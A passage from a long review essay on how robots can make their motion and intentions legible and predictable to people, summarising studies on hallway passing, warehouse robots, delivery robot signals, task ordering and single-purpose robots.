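Twenty people tried a simulated version, steering a dot towards one of two targets close together. The program stopped halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people said the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials and named the right target in 54 per cent, little better than chance. With a medium weight on legibility, both figures rose to 96 per cent, and with a high weight to 99 per cent. The high weight did not further improve people's ratings of the collaboration, and some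 of them found the robot too assertive.

In a test with a real arm and two boxes 8 centimetres apart, 15 people rated legible assistance as much more intuitive, at 8.3 out of 10 compared with 5.1. Reaches took 12 per cent longer, rising from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Effort fell by 27 per cent, but this figure is for the average push on the joystick at any moment, and the legible reaches lasted longer. Multiplying average effort by average duration gives a fall in total effort of about 18 per cent. The paper argues that users would gladly accept the extra second in return for less effort. This is plausible for people who find steering tiring, but participants weren't asked to make that choice.

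Neither experiment tested what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should expose the mistake early, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so near the wrong box the user's command might make up only a fifth of the movement. Steering against the arm would lower the robot's confidence and return some control to the user, though perhaps not quickly enough to avoid a struggle. The paper warns that a user could find such an error harder to ignore.

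### Meeting a robot in a hallway

A person walking towards a robot in a hallway can usually see that it is going to the other end, but she needs to know which side it will pass her on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reports two studies in which Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested how much this matters.

In the first, 45 people walked back and forth along an artificial hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A mobile robot called Stretch 2 always travelled the other way, so they met it head on each time. Everyone did five trials of about 80 seconds, each with a different controller, the software that decides how the robot moves. All five planned three seconds ahead and took account of progress and the risk of collision. They differed in what the robot's motion was meant to reveal:

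- The destination controller had the two ends of the hallway as its goal set, and favoured movements that showed which end the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller had left and right as its goal set. It used a side assigned at random and kept to it whatever the walker did.
- The adjusted-side controller had the same two options, but estimated from the walker's movements which side she would take and steered the robot to the other.
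- Social Momentum, a method that Mavrogiannis had helped to develop earlier, starts from the fact that two walkers who pass each other also turn around each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The controller calculates the direction and strength of this turning and favours movements that reinforce it.
- The functional controller had no signal at all.

| Controller | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Time with a clear pass ahead (s) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
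|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adjusted side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Functional | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

People rated the robot as significantly more competent with Social Momentum or the adjusted side than with any of the other three controllers. The researchers also measured walkers' average acceleration, which is higher when people speed up and slow down abruptly. It was highest with the destination controller. It was significantly lower with the three controllers that signalled a side than with the destination or functional controllers, and those three did not differ significantly from one another. Signalling any side was enough to smooth people's walking, but their opinion of the robot improved only when the choice of side took account of them.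 One person said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

The destination controller did badly because of the shape of a hallway. Both ends lie on the centre line, so the motion that best reveals the destination is to drive straight down the middle. This is also the most predictable motion, so the robot's behaviour was nearly ideal by the original definitions, but the walker learned nothing new from it and the robot stayed in her way. People complained that it "ignored my location". It also did a smaller share of the avoiding than the functional robot, presumably because the controller rewarded it for keeping to the centre line.

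### Did people understand the robot?

After each trial, people also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell "where the robot wants to go". This was the study's most direct measure of legibility, and the five controllers did not differ significantly on it. The question's wording may partly explain this. The robot always went to the far end, so people who took the question to be about its destination could have given the same answer every time.

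Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for signs of understanding in how people moved. At each moment, they calculated how close the walker and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They measured how long before the meeting this predicted distance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. This happened 1.63 seconds before the meeting with Social Momentum, but only 0.08 seconds before it with the destination controller, when the two were practically side by side.

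The researchers interpret a longer time as a sign that the walker recognised the robot's intention sooner, but other explanations are possible. The predicted distance depends on both parties, so a robot that moves aside early will increase it even if the walker is looking elsewhere. The controllers with the longest times were also those under which the robot did more of the avoiding. The fixed-side controller is the most informative case because it led to early clearance and smooth walking without taking into account which side suited the walker. But it also moved the robot off the centre line, which may itself explain the early clearance. The experiment is good evidence for moving to one side early, but weaker evidence that people benefited by inferring what the robot would do.

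People tended to pass the robot on one particular side, doing so in 69 per cent of all encounters, but this habit can't explain the results. It was strongest with the destination and functional controllers, at 81 and 76 per cent, because they left the choice to the walker, and these controllers did worst on coordination. Such habits vary between countries, so building one into a robot is risky. *Look Further* (2026), a study of a robot for residential buildings in Japan, accepted only participants who had lived in the country for at least a year, so that they would know the local traffic rules.

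A robot that adjusts to the walker can also get into a stand-off, like two people who keep stepping the same way. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) presents a method that provably breaks this deadlock by making the robot commit quickly to one side, even when nothing favours either. In the paper's experiments, a robot with a preferred side still got past people who chose the conflicting side, but it passed closer to those who made no room for it.

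### Walkers with something else on their minds

Much of this research assumes that the observer is paying attention. Goyal and colleagues allow for distraction by adding a number λ to the model of the observer:

$$P(g \mid \xi) = \frac{\exp(-C(\xi, g)/\lambda)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(-C(\xi, g')/\lambda)}$$

Here g is the robot's intention, such as passing on the left, and C(ξ, g) is the cost of the observed motion given that intention. The larger λ is, the less the walker learns from the motion. If the cost of the motion so far is 1 unit higher for passing on the right than for passing on the left, a walker with a λ of 1 is 73 per cent sure that the robot will pass on the left. With a λ of 5, she is only 55 per cent sure.

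In the second study, another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met the robot under Social Momentum, the adjusted side and the functional controller. The researchers compared them with the attentive people from the first study, and expected legible motion to help the distracted people more because they would be less able to resolve a conflict themselves.

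The extra task took up people's attention. They walked at 0.96 metres a second instead of 1.11 and reported twice the mental demand. Their acceleration was still significantly lower with Social Momentum than with the functional controller, but the adjusted side no longer had a significant advantage. Both still produced a clear pass earlier than the functional controller did, at 2.35 seconds before the meeting for Social Momentum and 1.78 for the adjusted side, compared with 0.81. But people's ratings of the three no longer differed significantly.

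Goyal and colleagues' statistics give little support to their suggestion that legible motion may guide distracted people without their noticing. They tested directly whether distraction changed the effect of any controller and found no evidence that it did, in either the ratings or the movements. The missing differences in the ratings could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that some of the benefit to coordination remained when people were distracted, and that distraction did not increase it.

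The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres a second, about a third of walking pace, which probably let people concentrate on their phones without fear of a collision. People may respond differently to faster robots. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reports on 32 people who walked past a robot travelling at 1.4 or 2.8 metres a second. Some were more comfortable than others throughout the experiment, and repeated passes at the same speed did not make people more comfortable.

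### What warehouse workers asked for

Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* reports five small studies from Amazon warehouses, where robots were starting to move carts of goods among people who did the same job. Participants in laboratory studies, by contrast, can leave if they dislike the robot, and they seldom have to push anything heavy. Fraune and Knepper held focus groups with 24 workers, and one of the two researchers worked a shift moving carts. Sixteen people walked around with a robot that used lights as turn signals. Eleven workers and managers gave their views on Proteus, a low robot that drives under a cart and lifts it, and 20 people acted out encounters, with some playing the robot.

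Above all, workers wanted consistency. They asked for straight lines, a steady distance from the walls, few jerks and no sudden reversing. Nobody suggested anything like legible motion. When people playing the robot met someone head on, they waved or pretended to flash an indicator, as a car would, rather than swinging early to one side. The researchers had raised the subject of lights themselves in one of the studies, but the preference also came up in the others. Fraune and Knepper don't take this preference as evidence against legible motion, which workers may never have thought of. They also warn that people sometimes ask for behaviour they turn out to dislike. At the time of writing, they had not tested any of the suggestions on a robot.

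Workers also wanted to know each robot's destination, although this information had proved useless in the laboratory hallway. One suggested a sign on the robot's back showing the number of its drop-off point. The two findings are consistent because the people had different decisions to make. The participant in the hallway had only one way to go and had to choose a side. A worker with a heavy cart can choose between routes, and on the shift Fraune and Knepper describe, people chose the quieter aisle and sometimes turned round to avoid passing. If she knows where the robot is going, she can tell whether it will turn off before it reaches her.

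When workers couldn't avoid meeting a robot, they too cared which side it took. They suggested that robots should keep off the centre of the aisle, so that anyone approaching could immediately see the free space. This is close to what the fixed-side controller did. Among themselves, however, workers hardly favoured either side. They went wherever poles and pallets left room, and the person with the lighter load gave way. Pallets would sometimes block a robot that always kept to the same side.

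Workers said a robot shouldn't behave differently because someone is in a hurry, which seems to conflict with the success of the adjusted side. But most of them assumed at first that the robots were too simple to take account of people, and offered to go round them. When the researchers asked them to imagine a cleverer robot, they wanted it to give way. Fraune and Knepper recommend giving people priority as long as the robot still appears consistent, but don't say how to do both.

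Real robots also make movements that nobody planned as a signal. The warehouse robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects and stopped. One worker saw a robot halt for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, although the worker knew nothing about what it could sense. An emergency stop also overrides any planned motion, so a robot that brakes often will be hard to make legible, however good its planner is.

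### Matching the signal to the decision

A designer who wants legible motion has to identify the choice the other person faces before deciding what belongs in the goal set. The worker in the tea task needed to know which cup the robot was reaching for so that she could choose ingredients. The joystick user had to decide whether to let go, so she needed to know what the robot had inferred about her. In tasks where no decision depends on how the robot moves, refining its motion may achieve very little.

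Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019), in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, asked 38 people to help a wheeled robot clear up cups in a house. On half of its trips the robot sped up and slowed down at a constant rate, and on the other half it did so gently, as animators recommend for lifelike movement. The change made no significant difference to ratings of the robot's safety, intelligence or likeability. The robot came to the same place each time to collect a cup, so people had no goal to infer. In a pilot test, though, one person had been unsure when to hand over the cup. The researchers solved this by having the robot raise its torso 10 centimetres when it was ready.

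Schulz and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 80 years old, an unusually wide range. The average age was 22 in the first hallway study and 24 in the second, and the first group came from a university and considered themselves fairly familiar with robotics. Older people may walk more slowly, see less well or be warier of an approaching machine, and any of these could change how early the robot needs to signal. *Look Further* recruited 42 people, mostly in their thirties and forties, but all of them worked for the same company.

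The encounters were also brief. Participants in the hallway spent less than seven minutes in total with the moving robot, and those in the tea task saw each type of motion for four orders. Some of the warehouse workers had spent months near Proteus, and the robots discussed in the focus groups had been in use for over two years, but nobody asked these people to compare legible with predictable motion. We don't know how a legible robot seems to someone who has worked beside it for a year. That worker may know its routine so well that she learns nothing new from the early swing.

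## Task order, lights and displays as signs of what comes next

People who know a robot's job may still not know the order in which it will do the parts. If a household robot picks up a knife while you are cooking together, you can tell from legible motion that it is going to slice the vegetables. To plan your own work around it, you also need to know which vegetable it will slice first. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce a planner that orders a robot's actions so that people can predict the rest from the first few.

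### An order that gives away the rest

The t-predictability of a robot's plan is the probability that an observer who knows the overall task and has seen the first t actions will correctly infer all the remaining ones. When t is 0, this is the ordinary predictability of the whole plan. Unlike a legible robot, which has to reveal a goal that is already fixed, a t-predictable robot can look for a plan with an ending that is easy to guess and a beginning that points to it.

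The model of the observer is much like the one behind the legibility score:

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(-\kappa\,c^*)}{\sum_{r}\exp(-\kappa\,c_r)}$$

Here c* is the cost of the remaining actions the robot will actually take, and the sum covers every possible way r of finishing the task from that point. The rationality constant κ sets how strongly she expects the robot to choose the lowest-cost ending. If κ is 0, she thinks all endings are equally likely, and if it is very large, she is certain the robot will choose the lowest-cost one.

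Suppose a delivery robot has parcels for three addresses, A, B and C. C is at the bottom of a hill that the robot climbs slowly, so few people would expect it to deliver there first. Cost is measured in minutes, and κ is 1.

| First stop | Minutes to reach it | Order of the rest | Minutes for the rest | Probability after the first stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B, then C | 6 | 0.62 |
| A | 2 | C, then B | 6.5 | 0.38 |
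| B | 4 | A, then C | 5 | 0.95 |
| B | 4 | C, then A | 8 | 0.05 |

The quickest route starts at A and takes 8 minutes. But once the robot has reached A, the two ways of finishing differ by only half a minute, and the observer gives the correct one a probability of 62 per cent. If the robot goes to B first, leaving A until last would mean a slow climb back up the hill, so the observer is 95 per cent sure that it will stop at A on the way down. This route takes one minute longer than the quickest.

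The advantage depends on when she has to guess and how well she judges the time each route takes. Before the robot moves, she gives the quickest route a probability of about 0.5 and the route through B only 0.18, so the route through B is a poor choice if she has to plan her day in advance. If κ were 5, she would be 92 per cent sure of the quickest route after the first stop, so the extra minute could add little to her certainty. Fisac and colleagues expect κ to be lower for harder tasks, and suggest estimating it from people's guesses.

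With many stops, the planner can't add up every possible ending, so it counts only the few most efficient ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut chose the same plan as the full calculation 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2. Its worst choice scored 89.5 per cent of the best possible score. The idea also applies to movement through a room. A robot that could take either of two passages would choose the narrower one, because it leaves fewer reasonable ways to continue.

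### Guessing the order

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner online with 200 people, who watched three robots of different colours visit five or six targets. One robot took the shortest route, one maximised 1-predictability and one maximised 2-predictability. Depending on their group, people saw none, one or two of a robot's moves, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

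People guessed best when the number of moves they saw matched the number assumed in planning, although among people who saw two moves, the 2-predictable robot's lead over the 1-predictable one was not statistically significant. The model's predicted accuracy for each layout and condition had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual accuracy. The researchers had chosen the 15 layouts partly for their large predicted gains, so the average benefit would probably be smaller in layouts chosen at random.

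The 2-predictable robot also made some people angry, and one person wanted to "beat this robot against a wall". The harshest comments came from people who had to guess after one move or none, when the robot's odd opening could not yet help them. Even people who saw both moves were often confused or frustrated by them, and they liked this robot no better than the 1-predictable one.

The formula helps explain the odd openings because the cost of the first t actions cancels out, as the cost of the path so far did in the legibility score. The planner can therefore produce a very wasteful start if it makes the ending clear. Fisac and colleagues suggest planning for a weighted mixture of several values of t. A limit on total cost, like the one Dragan and Srinivasa placed on legible reaches, might also help.

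The robot that took the shortest route was the most efficient of the three, but people who had seen one or two of its moves compared it to "a dysfunctional computer".

In a second experiment, 14 people used a phone to steer a small toy robot while a larger robot visited five targets by itself. They had to get the toy to the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot arrived, so a wrong guess about the order could lose them the round. They won significantly more rounds when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot. This test was in one way fairer than the first, because it included some layouts where online participants had guessed better with the shortest route. However, the study was small, and nobody had to share a space with the larger robot in person.

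### Plans that make sense afterwards

A plan is explicable if it matches one of the plans the observer would expect from the robot, but that doesn't make it easy to foresee. In the delivery example, the observer would accept either way of finishing after A, so both are explicable, but she can't tell which one the robot will choose. Going to B first looks odd to someone who knows that A is nearer, but it makes the rest of the plan easy to guess. Much of the anger at the 2-predictable robot was a reaction to moves that people couldn't explain.

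In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe two remedies for behaviour that doesn't fit an observer's mental model. The robot can act as she expects, or it can explain itself to change what she expects. If the delivery robot announced that the office at B was about to close, its first move would no longer look odd.

A screen on the robot's lid could list the stops in order. The robot could then take the quickest route, and people would know the whole plan before it moved. Fisac and colleagues focused on actions partly because explicit messages may be unsuitable outdoors or in a busy factory. The pavement is a good place to see how much of a message people take in.

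### Lights and sounds on a delivery robot

Delivery robots from the company Starship are knee-high boxes on six wheels, with red turn signals at the back that come on a few moments before a manoeuvre. Maasikamäe (2024), who drew on almost seven years as a tester at Starship for *How to Share Sidewalks With Autonomous Robots?*, had often seen the robots turn 90 degrees without clear warning and cut across someone's path. By contrast, a pedestrian who is going to turn left usually starts drifting left well before the turn, and other people adjust.

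Maasikamäe built new signals from an LED strip, cardboard and kitchen foil, taped them to a robot's lid and filmed it on a street corner in Tallinn. She then showed 12 people the videos, pausing each video just before the manoeuvre to ask what the robot would do next.

| Manoeuvre | Signal | Correct predictions (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, start or stop | The robot's existing lights | 0 |
| Turn | Blinking light along one edge of the lid | 5 |
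| Turn | The same light with a ticking sound | 9 |
| Turn | Blinking arrow on the lid | 12 |
| Stop | Lid lights up red | 10 |
| Emergency stop | Lid blinks red | 6 |
| Emergency stop | Lid blinks red with a warning sound | 10 |
| Start | Lid lights up | 7 |
| Start | Lid lights up and wheels move up and down | 6 |

These numbers aren't a reliable ranking of the signals, because everyone saw the videos in the same order. Several people realised only after three or four videos that they should be watching the lid. One said, "I'm learning from my mistakes." The ticking sound may have helped less than the rise from 5 to 9 suggests. Maasikamäe also recruited her participants through friends and colleagues. In addition, a person sitting in front of a paused video pays more attention than someone walking while looking at a phone.

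The failure of the existing lights is harder to dismiss, even though the learning effect may have put them at a disadvantage too. People described them as tiny or insignificant. One person concluded that the robot would keep going straight because it wasn't signalling. Someone who expects a robot to signal, but misses the signal, may be more confident that it will go straight than if it had no lights.

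People were quickest to understand signals they knew from the road. Everyone understood the arrow, and those who recognised the stop light said it reminded them of a car's brake lights. But they tended to prefer the light along the edge to the arrow as a turn signal. Some people watched the back of the robot, as they would a car's, and so missed the lid.

The wheel movements had no such precedent. Maasikamäe hoped they would work as body language, but some people thought the robot was broken or stuck, and one found it frightening. Another had seen these robots shake off snow, so the movement already had a meaning for him. The blinking red lid was ambiguous too. Most of the people who misread it thought the robot had reached its destination, and with the warning sound added, one of them thought the robot was calling its customer.

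A signal also has to reach people at different distances and speeds. A woman who imagined pushing a pram thought she might miss lights near the ground but would see the lid. A roller skater who sometimes travels at 35 to 40 kilometres an hour said she might see the lid too late to react. Reflections on the glossy white lid hid the lights from some viewers. Sound could help people with poor sight, but someone wearing headphones can't hear it, and it may wake people at night.

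An arrow shows which way a robot will turn but not exactly where it will go. A path projected onto the ground could show both, so someone in a hallway would know which side to take without the robot having to exaggerate its movement. Pagliarani and colleagues include such motion previews among the cues that can help people anticipate a robot's actions. In bright light outdoors, projections would probably be even harder to see than the signals on the lid were.

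### What the robot is for, and whose it is

Passers-by may also want to know who owns a robot and what it is for. *FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026) proposes eight rules for robots in public places, with people who never chose to deal with one in mind. Four concern ownership. The robot should carry its operator's name in readable letters, give a way to contact someone responsible, show signs that people look after it, and display any registration or certificate it really has. The other four concern purpose. People should be able to see what the robot is doing at that moment, where it generally goes, what its job is, and how it benefits the neighbourhood.

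These rules help with prediction in different ways. A label such as "food delivery" changes an observer's prior expectations of the robot. A simplified route map shows her where it is likely to turn off. The operator's phone number doesn't help her predict the next movement, but she will need it if the robot blocks her way and won't move. Høystad compares the number to the contact details on scaffolding, and thinks that a robot out on the street at 11 at night implies a company that will answer the phone at that hour.

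The warehouse workers in the Amazon study wanted to know each robot's destination, but privacy limits what a delivery robot can reveal about where it is going. Høystad considers it acceptable to show that a robot is going to a café, but not that it is going to a particular person's home. Too much information can also be a problem, because people won't notice the one signal that matters if a robot flashes, scrolls text and plays animations all the time.

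To test the guidelines, Høystad asked 62 people to rate AI-generated pictures of robots that followed or broke them. People rated the robots that followed the guidelines significantly higher for acceptance, and the cues made the robots' purpose and ownership clearer. Pictures can show whether people understand a label, but not whether it helps them predict what a moving robot will do. Høystad also cites a study by Inoue and colleagues in which displaying a delivery robot's status and speed reduced pedestrians' anxiety. That is closer to a real encounter, though feeling less anxious doesn't necessarily mean that pedestrians can better predict the robot's behaviour.

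### Showing how the robot decides

A display can also show why a robot is or isn't acting. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2021) describes FAMILIAR, a control system meant to be simple enough for a beginner to follow. It turns the robot's sensor data into plain facts, such as whether a person is in view. Each behaviour can start only when certain facts are true and, in some cases, other behaviours have finished. The robot carries out one behaviour at a time, and a live display enlarges the current one. The display shows met conditions in green and unmet ones in red, so a user who wonders why nothing is happening can look for the unmet condition.

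Hindemith and colleagues tested this online with 81 people, who had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot three areas of a flat. For each area, they had to move a figure into the robot's view, type a command that made it follow, lead it to the right place and tell it that they had arrived. Everyone watched a roughly eight-minute video about the system and could see a diagram of it. One group also had the live display, a second first programmed the robot's behaviours in a tutorial, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

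| Group | People | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 20 | 13 |
| Live display | 21 | 17 |
| Programming | 20 | 12 |
| Programming and live display | 20 | 12 |

The live display did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about how the robot worked. More people completed the task with only the display than with only the diagram, but the paper reports no statistical test of that difference, and chance could easily produce a gap this small. Encouragingly, among people who completed the task, those with the display moved out of the robot's view less often (6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2), though this difference was not quite significant either.

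Programming had the reverse effect, improving people's knowledge of the system but not their success with the robot. This was partly because some people couldn't finish the tutorial, or finished it too late to do much teaching. Of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot even one area, 14 were in the two programming groups.

People who completed the task also knew more about the system, and the paper concludes that knowledge of a robot's architecture improves interaction. But they answered the questions after using the robot, so they may have learned how it worked by completing the task. The results for programming are also evidence against a simple link between knowing more and doing better.

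Many of the failures came mainly from how people used the interface rather than from the architecture. The box for typing commands looked like a messaging app, and some people talked to the robot as if it were a chatbot that would answer anything. Many never opened the list of commands it understood. Others got the robot to follow them to the right place but never told it they had arrived. The familiar design made the box easy to use but also gave people a false idea of the robot.

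In a laboratory study from the HRI 2026 conference, summarised by the research centre MCML, 36 people watched a robot sort things according to rules. They understood its actions better when it gave a partial explanation and left them to work out the rest than when it explained everything or nothing. A bystander with two seconds to choose which side to pass on has no time to work out the rest, so the result applies better to people learning to work with a robot than to people walking past one.

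### Can a signal make up for unclear motion?

Pagliarani and colleagues believe that people should be able to understand a robot mainly from its motion. They think signals should resolve any remaining ambiguity, not compensate for confusing motion. They argue for this position but don't test it.

The arrow on the delivery robot is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The robot drove straight and then turned, much as it did with its existing lights, but correct predictions rose from 0 to 12. Learning explains some of this increase, but probably not all of it. When a person only needs to know which way the robot will turn, a good signal can apparently make up for motion that doesn't indicate the direction in advance.

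Sometimes a robot has no motion to read. A parked robot that is about to set off looks the same as one that will stay there for an hour. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, giving way, changing its plan or failing. A light, a short message or a gesture like the raised torso in Schulz and colleagues' experiment can show people which of these is happening.

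Still, there are good reasons to improve the motion first. A signal doesn't help people who don't see or hear it, and a correct prediction is little use without time to act on it. Several of Maasikamäe's interviewees wanted the robot to turn more smoothly and give them time to react, and the skater asked for slower manoeuvres as well as lights at the front and back. Signals can also contradict the motion. If a humanoid robot looks at one person while reaching towards another, adding a third cue may make it harder to tell whose turn it is. The rule therefore seems sound for a robot already moving among people, but too strict for starts, pauses and changes of mode.

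Untrained people can understand some signals immediately, especially arrows and red brake lights. They are much less reliable at reading signals that a designer has invented, or familiar ones that have several meanings. Pagliarani and colleagues want manufacturers to agree on a standard set of signals, like traffic signals, for what robots can and can't do, so that people could apply what they learned from one robot to the next. Seeing robots regularly may not be enough to teach people what their signals mean. Delivery robots have driven around Tallinn since 2015, but none of Maasikamäe's interviewees, including a regular Starship customer, could tell from the existing lights what the robot was about to do.

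## Robots built for a single purpose

Companies build and sell single-purpose robots for one kind of task and general-purpose robots for many. The delivery robots in Tallinn are single-purpose, so passers-by who know their job can rule out most other things a robot might do, even if they don't notice its lights.

An observer has few goals to consider when a robot has only one job, and can often tell that job from the robot's shape. For example, a low disc with brushes underneath is recognisable as a floor cleaner. The manufacturer also knows in advance what the robot will do and can assess the risks of that use.

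NIST, the US standards agency, says in a blog post, *I was told there would be robots*, that a robot can be made easier to use when its designers know the task, because they can fit the controls to the robot's users. Otherwise, they have to anticipate and design for every use they mean to support.

Even a clear request to a general-purpose robot leaves many details unspecified. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) imagines an owner who wants a robot to prepare the living room for visitors without moving the children's puzzle. Her request doesn't mention most of the objects in the room, any of the steps, or how tidy the room should be. She knows the task, but she can't predict what the robot will pick up next or when it will stop.

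### What a strong prior is worth

In the worked example with two bottles, a hand halfway along the straight path was 2.08 times as likely to be there if it was heading for the right-hand bottle as if it was heading for the left-hand one. Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's prior odds by that ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \xi)}{P(\text{left} \mid \xi)} = 2.08 \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})}$$

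An observer who starts with even odds is 68 per cent sure that the robot is heading for the right-hand bottle. If she knows that the robot's job takes it to that bottle 95 per cent of the time, her odds rise from 19 to 1 to about 39.5 to 1, and she is 97.5 per cent sure. In the same scene, the widest swing made the path 39 per cent longer and brought an observer with even odds to only 95 per cent. Knowing the robot's job therefore makes her more certain than the widest swing would, and the robot can still move directly.

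The number of goals matters too. Suppose the observer thinks several goals are equally likely, and each wrong goal fits the motion as badly as the left-hand bottle did.

| Goals in the goal set | Belief in the true goal, halfway along the straight path |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

A strong prior misleads the observer on the rare occasions when it is wrong. If the robot that reaches for one bottle 95 per cent of the time goes for the other, a straight reach leaves her 90 per cent sure of the wrong bottle at the halfway point. Even the widest swing would make her only 52 per cent sure of the right one. Averaged over all the robot's trips, her confidence in the true goal is still 93 per cent, far better than the 68 per cent for a robot that goes for each bottle equally often. But a manufacturer that adds an occasional second job to a single-purpose robot should expect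 people to misread it whenever it does that job.

### A known job doesn't fix the next movement

Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar single-purpose robots. More than 50 million Roombas have worked in private homes, according to Pagliarani and colleagues, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the reliability of such machines to their fixed task. People know what a robot vacuum cleaner is for, but they may not know which room it will clean next or whether it is about to turn towards a glass on the floor. Some models change direction whenever they bump into something, while others map the floor and clean it in rows, and only the second kind has movements that are easy to predict. The delivery robots in Tallinn also have a single job, but even a regular customer couldn't tell from that when one was about to turn or stop.

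A stairlift, a seat on a rail, is at the other extreme. Anyone can predict its whole path, because the rail allows no other. A stairlift and a vacuum cleaner each have a single purpose, so the difference in predictability must come from how far each machine's construction restricts its movement. Some of the predictability that people credit to a narrow purpose probably comes from rails, fixed bases and short arms.

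People can know a robot's job without knowing what it will fail to notice. *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, an article from the American engineering society ASME, describes a woman who loved her Roomba for most of a year but got rid of it after it ran through cat faeces in 2019 and ruined a carpet. The robot was presumably cleaning the floor, as she expected, but she hadn't expected it to carry on through a mess that any person would have gone round.

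An owner who buys a separate machine for each chore has to learn how each one behaves, and each may have its own lights, noises and ways of getting stuck. But separate machines can help the owner avoid misplaced trust. Pagliarani and colleagues use the term "specificity" for trust that is tied to the right function, mode and moment, and they warn that someone who sees a robot grasp things reliably may assume it will also hand them over safely. The owner is less likely to make that mistake if one machine does the grasping and another, with its own record of successes and failures, does the handing over.

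### What people say they would choose

Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025), at the University of Washington, asked people to compare humanoid robots with special-purpose ones in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*. For each of eight tasks, they used AI image generators to make two pictures, one of a humanoid helping an older person and one of a machine built for that task. The humanoid looked the same every time. The special-purpose machines included a stairlift, a motorised wheelchair and a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner.

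In the first study, 40 people from the US and UK said which robot they would prefer at home for each task, and why. They then chose between one humanoid and a set of special-purpose robots.

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
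| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

In the second study, 36 people rated each robot in each task on ten statements about safety, reliability, privacy and similar concerns, and then ranked the pairs. They wanted the special-purpose robot significantly more than the humanoid for medication, getting around, stairs and vacuuming. Ratings for the other four tasks did not differ significantly. Overall, 21 people ranked the special-purpose robots first and 13 ranked the humanoid first.

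Radka and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer special-purpose robots. The overall votes support this only weakly, since chance could easily produce a lead of three among 40 people or eight among 36. The preferences for particular tasks are much clearer, but the special-purpose machine did best on the four tasks where it most resembled a product people can already buy. For dressing, cooking and laundry, the alternative to the humanoid was an imaginary robot arm, and the cooking arm held a sharp utensil that one person found "a little scary". People may have been choosing the more familiar machine, regardless of how many jobs it could do.

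In their comments, people described special-purpose robots as practical, cheaper, more reliable and "less intrusive", and humanoids as "bulky" and unnecessary for simple chores. The picture for stairs showed the humanoid carrying the person, and people feared that it would trip or run out of battery. Several also disliked its blank black face, which reminded one person of a security camera.

Everyone was told to assume that both kinds of robot had passed extensive tests and had approval from the FDA, the US medical regulator. This probably made them view the humanoid more favourably. When Radka and colleagues asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, all six said no.

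The studies used pictures and measured preference, so they don't show whether people could predict what the robots would do. Of the ten statements, the closest to predictability was about trusting the robot to do the task reliably. Researchers could test predictability directly by filming a single-purpose robot and a general-purpose one doing the same chore, pausing both videos partway and asking viewers what each robot will do next. Both robots would need to follow the same path, so that only the viewers' knowledge of each robot's purpose differed.

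### The case for general-purpose robots

In Sanctuary AI's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, Geordie Rose argues for general-purpose robots. He has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded a company that builds them. He concedes that a special-purpose machine will always be better at any one problem, but points out that the same was true of computers. Some early computers only calculated bomb trajectories, and the first general-purpose processors were worse at any given calculation than a dedicated machine could have been. General-purpose processors succeeded because people wanted a computer that could do many things. Rose's father, for example, bought one to run spreadsheets, and Rose, who was 12, played a dungeon game on it.

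The comparison supports a prediction about what people will buy, which may turn out to be right, but it is little evidence of whether buyers will be able to predict what their robots do. Unlike a computer, a robot can move unexpectedly when it runs the wrong program. Rose also points out that a processor works in a stable, engineered world and a robot doesn't. He thinks this is why attempts to build general-purpose robots had failed, while makers of special-purpose robots could avoid the problem by arranging the surroundings to suit the machine.

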